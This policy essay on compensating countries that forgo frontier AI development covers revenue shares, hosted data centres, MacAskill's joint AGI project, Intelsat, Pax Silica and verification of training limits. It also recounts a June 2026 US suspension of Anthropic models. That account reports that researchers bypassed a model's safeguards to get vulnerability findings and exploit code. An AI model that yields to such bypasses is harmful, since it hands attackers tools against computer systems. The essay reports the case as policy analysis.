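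Dennis and colleagues list five general problems with benefit sharing. It may be redundant if the market spreads AI quickly anyway, and conflicting interests may make agreement impossible. Sharing could also put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Leading states may refuse to share anything valuable with potential rivals, or may use what they share to coerce the recipients. Dennis and colleagues still think cooperation could leave both sides better off, and that governments could start with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure, while they negotiate over the rest.

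Supply contracts are the simplest form of payment, but firms that already dominate their part of the chip industry would win most of them without a political agreement. A revenue share could reach countries that have no such firms. Each country would receive a percentage of the programme's sales, much as the F-35 partners expected a levy on aircraft sold to later buyers. Under a related idea, the Windfall Clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites the clause as an example of deliberate benefit sharing, as opposed to leaving distribution to the market. Such promises are easy to make before the money exists, so a country relying on one would want to know which sales count and which court could enforce payment.

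### Hosting as an offset

A hosting obligation, like the data centre that a health ministry might demand from its AI supplier, comes closest to a defence offset.

The company would lose money if it had to build in a country where data centres take longer to start operating. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one takes 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. At that rate, building in Germany instead of the United States would cost the company about $800 million per centre. The researchers warn that their model is better at showing trends than exact sums. Still, the loss would be large enough for the company to try to recover it through its prices, as arms sellers do with offsets.

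A government can reduce this cost by speeding up permits and power connections. The paper advises against using tax cuts or cheap energy to attract companies, because the industry is already lucrative. A country that attracted its data centre with a large subsidy would be paying for much of its own compensation.

The more serious objection is that owning the land under a data centre does not give a country control of the models inside. The operator may be foreign, the chips are certainly foreign in most countries, and a model falls behind without updates from its developer. The authors accept this, but say that a government can inspect and tax a building on its territory, require local partners and negotiate with a company that has already invested there. They also suggest that a country with a few per cent of the world's AI capacity could gain influence by credibly threatening to switch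 it off.

Carrying out that threat would also cut off the country's own users and deter future investors. Britain held back from using its power over F-35 parts for a similar reason.

### Computing capacity in return for access

Most countries would want hosting to secure their access to the best models. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that no country outside the United States and China can realistically reach the frontier, and that the others should negotiate long-term supply instead. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with major developers. These would supply AI directly to the state and guarantee terms for private firms, which now mostly rely on ordinary subscriptions that the seller can change.

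Leicht describes three risks for importers and suggests a protection against each. A supplier might raise its prices, so customers should be able to switch models easily. It might divert scarce computing capacity to its own training runs or domestic customers, so a country should spread its purchases across several providers and locations. The exporting country might also cut off access completely, so he recommends secure local systems for national security work and, as a fallback, a less advanced developer in a closely allied country, such as France's Mistral. Iran could keep its F-14s flying for years on the spares it already had, but no country can stockpile AI in this way, because running a model takes computing capacity every day.

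Leicht has also proposed what he calls compute-for-access deals. A country would quickly build data centres and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, the companies would promise to sell in that country any model they sell in the United States. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to a treaty with Washington, because an unrelated dispute over trade or territory could end the treaty.

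But if Washington banned the export of a model, an AI company would have to obey, whatever its contracts promised. Leicht replies that companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby hard for exceptions. They might, and it would help somewhat, but the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme even though Lockheed Martin stood to sell it 100 aircraft.

These deals do not pay anyone to give up a frontier project. Leicht thinks most governments have no realistic project to give up, and his fallback even requires the allies to keep a developer of their own. The deals would leave a country in much the same position as an F-35 customer.

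### Shares and votes

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed something much closer to payment for restraint. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out his plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

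The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip production. Taiwan could join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI, and would divide its shares as follows:

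| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and private investors | 23% |

Founders would invest and receive profits in proportion to their shares. The other eight would hold less than 2% each on average. The F-35's foreign partners promised a similar share of development costs but never owned part of Lockheed Martin.

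Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals could not vote. The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 operations. To train a model above that limit, a member would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the limit later.

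A country could also accept the limit without joining. It would then be "in good standing" and entitled to cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and part of the 10% in the table. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused the limit would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade with members.

Half of the 10% would go to these countries in equal shares and half in proportion to their populations. If there were 150 of them, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.033% of the project from the equal half (5% ÷ 150) and 0.05% from the population half (1% of 5%), or about 0.083% in total.

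The value of the promise depends on where the limit is set. Scholefield and colleagues describe other proposals that would allow training above 10^23 or 10^24 operations only in a joint laboratory. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a country that accepted either limit would give up even models weaker than GPT-4. At 10^27 it would give up much less. But better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, so the project would have to lower its limit over time to keep models of the same ability out of reach, and members would find that they had promised more than they thought.

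### The case against an AI cartel

The United States might take over the project once the project had built a powerful enough AI. MacAskill would guard against this by placing half of the computing capacity in other founding countries and giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. F-35 buyers have worried about an American kill switch, whereas in this project the allies would have one they could use against the United States. The switches would protect the allies only if they were used before anyone had made a complete copy of the weights.

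Washington also has little obvious reason to agree to this while American companies lead the field. MacAskill answers that it would keep a majority of the votes and gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to keep American AI out of their markets. He concedes that such threats look far-fetched at present, but thinks governments would act very differently if they believed AGI was close. Even so, a chip embargo against the country that defends them seems desperate, and only a few of the founders could impose one.

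Some critics of such projects worry more about having a single project at all than about who joins it. They fear it could concentrate power, work slowly and make worse decisions than competing companies would. MacAskill shares these worries, but he thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one government acting alone, and that a developer with a long lead would have time to pause when a model looked dangerous. To get that lead, the project would train models with 3 to 10 times as much computation as anyone would otherwise have used. This would speed up AI at first to gain control over its pace later, a trade that MacAskill accepts but many people concerned about safety would not.

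For a small country, the plan offers better protection than Turkey had, at least on paper. The project would need a two-thirds vote to decide that a country was no longer in good standing, so the United States could not expel it alone. But the United States would host half of the data centres and could cut a country off before any dispute over the rules was settled.

### What became of Intelsat

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States had the technology and the money to build a network alone, but wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

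The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its agreement plus another 12.5% of the votes, so some Europeans had to support them. Members received a return on their investment, satellite service and free access to the organisation's inventions and technical data. Their firms won contracts in proportion to the country's investment, but only if their bids were competitive on price and quality. An AI programme could copy this rule, which falls between the F-35's best-value rule and Eurofighter's juste retour.

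Intelsat also restrained its members for a time. The 1964 agreements did not allow regional satellite systems alongside the global one. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival, but they lacked the technology, so they gave up little by accepting. The American position was weaker by the time the members negotiated permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40% and created a procedure for approving separate systems. Regional competitors followed in the 1980s, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

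So the restraint held while most members could not have built a rival anyway, and loosened as they became able to, which is a discouraging precedent for a permanent promise. Forethought draws a more hopeful lesson from Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellite communications, which lasted over a decade. MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly for AI, to cover the period when progress might be fastest and most dangerous. His draft treaty also calls for a renegotiation within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

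Forethought acknowledges that AI differs from satellites. AI is likely to have far greater military importance, which would make the United States less willing to share technical data. Private companies, not governments, lead its development. But the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese technology for AI much more than it depended on anyone for satellites, so its allies start with more bargaining power.

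### Pax Silica

The largest existing arrangement of this kind is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories. The projects are practical and fairly modest. For example, The National (2026) reported that an American official at a summit in June announced Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama.

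Pax Silica gives members a chance of investment and closer cooperation, but ITIF mentions no fixed share of the work, votes in a joint developer or portion of profits. What a country can get depends largely on what it already has to offer. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe controls an essential step in chip-making through ASML, but that its lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position.

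No public account of Pax Silica mentions a promise not to build frontier models, and such a promise would fit badly with its stated aims. The AI Opportunity Statement encourages countries to develop and deploy AI, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

Company deals have also stopped well short of the framework agreements that Leicht wants. He considers most of OpenAI's Stargate projects with individual countries too limited to supply a whole economy. He thinks a technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest, but it had stalled by the time he wrote. He doesn't mention any condition in the Stargate projects or the British agreement that the partner country stay out of frontier AI.

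The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) said it would create new opportunities for European business. The EU was also planning its own large computing clusters, called AI Gigafactories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that month that construction had not started and that the formal call for proposals was late. The EU caused those delays itself, and signing did not require it to drop the plan.

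## Whether AI work shares would be enough

A hosted data centre and some research jobs might satisfy a state with little chance of building a competitive model, because it would be giving up very little, but a state with a good chance would want much more. It is hard to tell which states have a good chance, and people who argue about this rarely estimate the probability.

### The chance of a competitive model

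A state that stays out of frontier AI gives up the profits a successful developer might earn. It also loses protection against being cut off by a foreign supplier, and it loses bargaining power, since a government with its own model can turn down a supplier's bad offer. How much these losses matter depends on whether its own project would have worked.

Few people think a mid-sized country could reach the frontier alone. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The blueprint argues that a group of countries could succeed where one would fail. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share the cost. They could also attract researchers back home, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI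 researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

The paper compares such a partnership with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national companies. It concludes that only the partnership would be competitive, independent and affordable. It projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and the leading training run $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion.

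Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, arrives at a far larger bill of about $500 billion over four years. His project would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. He describes the figures as informed guesses:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres, 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
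| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Supercomputers and rented capacity for early work | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for coding | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from the number of chips. The blueprint relies partly on five planned EU Gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each, none of which was under construction by June 2026. Leicht wants about 3 million chips, six times the Gigafactories' combined minimum. Abecassis and colleagues think clever methods can make up for much of the shortfall, and point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets. Leicht thinks the low costs people quote for Chinese models are misleading because they cover only the final training run, not the experiments behind it. Mistral's record since then supports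 him. The German researcher Jonas Geiping said in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

Washington could also block the sale of the chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials, so that the chip designer Nvidia would lobby Washington for the project. He admits that the allies would risk their best leverage on a single project. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if everything went well, but he doesn't expect governments to try.

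An article from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model. It notes that training one may cost more than $1 billion by 2027, but a rich country could afford that. The record of other countries is a stronger argument against building. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions, and none has produced a model as good as the leading American or Chinese ones. But they mostly worked separately, so their failures are weaker evidence against a joint project. The article recommends that Australia instead invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised data, and press Washington for early access to American models.

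None of these sources gives a probability. A range of 10% to 50% for a fully funded allied project seems to reflect the disagreement fairly. For a mid-sized country on its own, even 10% looks high.

### One data centre or a tenth of a frontier developer

Suppose a country that produces $1 trillion a year, roughly as much as Poland or Switzerland, agrees not to develop frontier AI in exchange for a one-gigawatt data centre that it would not otherwise have attracted.

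Leicht's estimate for five to six gigawatts implies that one gigawatt costs about $50 billion. If computing equipment makes up 80% of that, as in the research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, $40 billion goes on equipment, most of it imported. Suppose local firms win 60% of the remaining $10 billion, or $6 billion. Suppose also that half of this is value added, and that the builders would otherwise have produced 80% as much value on other projects. The country then makes a one-time gain of $600 million from an announced investment of $50 billion.

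Data centres need few people after construction. Meta promised about 500 permanent jobs at a Louisiana site planned for more than two gigawatts. If this centre also employs 500 people, at $100,000 a year each, and a fifth of those wages are additional, the gain is $10 million a year.

The figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply revenue of almost $24 billion a year for a gigawatt, of which under $1.2 billion pays for electricity. Suppose the country gains a tenth of the electricity sales, or $120 million. Suppose also that the operator books $1 billion of its profit locally and pays tax at 25%, which brings in another $250 million. Over ten years, ignoring interest and the cost of replacing chips, the whole package is worth:

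$0.6 billion + 10 × ($0.01 billion + $0.12 billion + $0.25 billion) = $4.4 billion

That averages $440 million a year, or 0.04% of the country's output.

The alternative is a 10% stake in Leicht's allied project, which would cost the country $50 billion. Nobody knows what a successful project would be worth, but Anthropic's value is a starting point. According to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*, Mistral was seeking a valuation of about $23 billion in June 2026, roughly a fortieth of the value of Anthropic, the American developer, which puts Anthropic at around $900 billion. The pessimistic column below uses this value, and the others assume that a frontier developer will be worth two to three times as much. All columns value a failed project at zero. Extra growth means output over ten years beyond what imported models would have brought, at zero, 0.5% or 1% of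 output a year.

| $ billion unless stated | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Value of the developer | 900 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| The country's 10% stake | 90 | 180 | 300 |
| Extra growth | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Stake and growth × chance of success | 9 | 69 | 200 |
| After paying the $50 billion | −41 | 19 | 150 |
| After subtracting the data centre package | none | 14.6 | 145.6 |
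| Share of the lead programme needed to close the gap | none | 0.8% | 4.9% |

The last row assumes that the lead country's programme is worth as much as the allied project would have been.

On the pessimistic figures, the country would lose money by building its own frontier AI, so it needs no compensation. On the middle figures, it would want 0.8% of the lead programme as well as the data centre. It could instead ask for a share of the hosted centre's revenue. Closing the $14.6 billion gap would take about $1.5 billion a year, or 6% of that revenue, which an operator might agree to. On the optimistic figures, closing the gap would take 61%, which no operator could pay.

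The data centre hardly affects the decision whether to build frontier AI. With the middle column's values, it raises the chance of success needed to make building worthwhile from about 22% to 24%. Where the operator books its profit matters more than the construction or the jobs. If the operator booked $5 billion a year locally instead of $1 billion, the package would be worth $14.4 billion and would cover most of the middle gap.

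Some of these assumptions favour restraint. A failed project could still rent out its data centres, and if that recovered 30% of its cost, the middle gap would grow to about $25 billion and the equity share to 1.4%. A tenth of the allied project would also bring the country about half a gigawatt of data centres, so not all of the hosted centre would be a net gain. However, the calculation favours building by including only four years of spending, although a developer must keep spending to stay at the frontier.

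Under MacAskill's plan, the smaller founding countries would hold just under 2% each on average, which is more than enough in the middle case and far too little in the optimistic one. But they would have to pay for their stakes, so the stakes would be only partly compensation. In the plan's example, a country outside the founding group would hold 0.083%, worth about $1.5 billion at the middle valuation, which is a tenth of what it would need.

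If every member of the allied project held 10% and wanted the same terms, the lead country would have to hand over about 8% of its programme in the middle case and almost half in the optimistic one. It could probably give up less. Leicht fears that Washington would tempt individual members away with investment and access to models. Once two or three had left, the others would be less likely to succeed and would settle for less.

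### How AI differs from a fighter

A country without its own fighter runs its hospitals and factories much the same, but frontier AI may become an input to most of the economy. If access to it raised output by 1%, the country would gain $10 billion a year, more than twenty times the average yearly gain from the data centre. A government with limited bargaining power should therefore use most of it to secure access and little of it to win construction contracts.

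Whether a country also needs to own a model depends on who keeps the profits. Abecassis and colleagues expect a few winners to keep most of them, because training a model is expensive and serving another customer is cheap. So far, competition has passed some of the gain to users. Anthropic had planned to remove its Fable 5 model from subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July 2026 it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison attributed the change mainly to competition from OpenAI (*Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026). Anthropic later priced *Claude Fable 5.2* at 20% less than the previous version.

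An agreement to limit the number of AI developers would weaken competition between them, so states that gave up their own projects could end up paying more for AI. A share of revenue would partly protect these states, since it would rise with the price, but their businesses would still pay the higher price. A price cap would protect them better.

Models also age much faster than fighters. An air force can fly a jet for thirty years, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling its second successor by December. A country that accepted a copy of today's best model in return for not building its own would have a second-rate model within a year. It would need a promise of future models, so it would have to trust the lead country for as long as the agreement lasted. Rapid ageing also makes building a model less attractive. Leicht reckons that a new frontier model would help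 the allies for about three months unless they could turn it into a business that paid for the next one.

Automation could reduce the value of research jobs as a work share. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work at frontier developers in 2027, and budgets $40 billion over four years for only about 3,000 technical staff, or more than $3 million a year each. If a lead programme paid as well, 300 posts would bring a country $1 billion a year in salaries, and income tax at 40% would raise $400 million, about as much as the whole data centre package. But this income would last only as long as the programme needed the researchers. F-35 suppliers can expect orders for decades, but nobody can promise AI researchers work for that long. A government offered a fixed number of research posts would do better to ask for a share of revenue, which automation might increase.

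### The case for buying access

If access is cheap and reliable, a country can get most of the economic growth from AI without owning a model. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can develop models like Anthropic's best. In comments to a German science press office, reported by The Decoder, he said Europe should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and back those contracts with credible trade threats.

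In the middle case, if a state can get all the extra growth by importing AI, building its own adds only a stake in the company. The expected value of building then falls from $19 billion to $4 billion, which the data centre package would cover.

Leicht also dismisses the cheaper option of a national developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington keeps the best models to itself, a second-rate model won't make up for losing them, and if it doesn't, a country can import something better. This overlooks the possibility that Washington could cut off ordinary models too, which would make a second-rate national model very useful. Buying access is probably right for most countries as long as such a cutoff remains unlikely, but Washington ordered a narrower one in June 2026.

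### Nineteen days in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality,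 so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models, including other companies' models, could do the same. This is the company's own account, though Anthropic also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

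Allied governments had done nothing to provoke the order. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Canada's prime minister warned against relying on a few American companies. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders wanted Fable 5 back and called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, was calmer and spoke of "teething problems".

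G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, some delegations talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats said these partners could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron said he expected progress in the following weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

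Americans got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which Lutnick's letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing capacity for government research. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. So foreign customers got back a slightly more restrictive product on terms their governments had not negotiated.

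The suspension probably did little economic damage, because the models were three days old and people could go back to earlier ones. It would cost more in an economy that depended on frontier AI. For the country in the example, if frontier access were worth 1% of output, nineteen days without it would cost:

$10 billion × 19 ÷ 365 = about $520 million

That is more than the hosted data centre brings in during an average year.

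The US government has continued to decide who gets new models first. By the time it lifted the June controls, it was also controlling access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went first to a small number of approved American organisations, according to the United States Studies Centre. The government later told developers to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had judged them secure. Britain got this order reversed in October, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

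### Guarantees that might survive another order

A contract with the developer would not have helped much in June. Leicht's compute-for-access deals would cover only models sold in the United States, and Anthropic did not offer these two models to anyone from 12 to 26 June. After some Americans regained access to Mythos 5, the order would have overridden the contract.

Hosting the hardware also gives a country less protection than it seems to. An American rule on the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It mainly concerns centres that sell substantial computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, but it can apply to chips that are already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access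 to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a centre starts serving such a customer, its owner or operator needs American permission. The rule does not threaten ordinary allied customers, but a later one could use the same method against them.

Status as a trusted partner would be worth more if it came with a set procedure for blocking models. The Australian article suggests that independent experts should test a model before a government blocks it, and that Washington should block only what the evidence supports. In June, such experts might have found within days that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Requiring thirty days' notice to allies would also help, but a president who believed the danger was urgent would probably ignore the requirement.

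If Washington ordered a cutoff, a copy of the model weights held in the country would keep working as long as local people controlled the computers and were willing to defy the order. The copy would lose value within months, so it is best as a stopgap for hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Washington would also have to approve the export, and might refuse because thieves could copy the weights.

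Money is easier to protect than access. An order that stops access to a model does not by itself stop dividend payments, though Turkey is still waiting for the money it paid for its F-35s. The lead country could deposit money in a bank outside its jurisdiction, to be paid out automatically if it suspended access. In the example, $2.5 billion would cover a 90-day suspension. The payout would make a hasty order more expensive without requiring any government or company to break the law, but it would not restore the service.

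### Checking that nobody is building

The lead country would want to know that the others were keeping their promise. Nobody can inspect research in people's heads, so checks would have to focus on large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity.

Some of the necessary record-keeping is starting for other reasons. Under the November rule, exporters should keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers and the customers' owners. A centre's failure or refusal to supply enough information counts as a warning sign. The rule's threshold is low, at computing capacity equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, added up across linked sites. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

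These records would show who has the chips but not what they are doing with them. An inspector would also need computing logs, or monitoring devices attached to the chips, to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training a model. A state could try to evade a limit by splitting a training run into smaller ones, or by using a foreign model's answers to train its own.

The compensation itself would make a violation easier. Leicht's figures imply more than 500,000 chips per gigawatt. If 500,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, the hosted centre performs 5 × 10^20. MacAskill's limit is 10^27 operations, so the time needed to reach it is:

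10^27 ÷ (5 × 10^20) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

By the same method, 750 H100s would take about a century at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each. One large hosted centre is therefore a much greater concern than hundreds of small ones.

A host state that wanted to cheat would first have to take control of the data centre. If an American company ran it, the company would notice immediately, and Washington could stop supplying parts and software. Having a foreign company run the centre makes cheating harder, but leaves the host with little protection if the lead country cuts off access. A lead country that wanted easy checks would therefore insist on running the centre itself, while a cautious host would want its own staff in the control room.

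Trained people are harder to keep track of. Leicht's project depends on hiring former employees of frontier laboratories, which he describes as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage because they take their methods with them. A research share would spread the same knowledge with the lead country's permission. That knowledge would go out of date, and the people who had it would need good AI agents to compete. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Still, a state with a gigawatt of data centre capacity on its territory and a few hundred returning researchers could restart its own AI programme much faster than one that had received only dividends.

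The lead country could reduce this risk by offering work in safety testing and local adaptation instead of training methods, and by making a state forfeit its equity if it resumed a national project. But a penalty set when the agreement is signed may soon be too small. In the middle case, the data centre and the 0.8% stake compensate the state for giving up a project worth $19 billion to it. If the chips and training the state received raised the project's chance of success from 30% to 50%, the project would be worth $65 billion, and the compensation would cover less than a third of that value.
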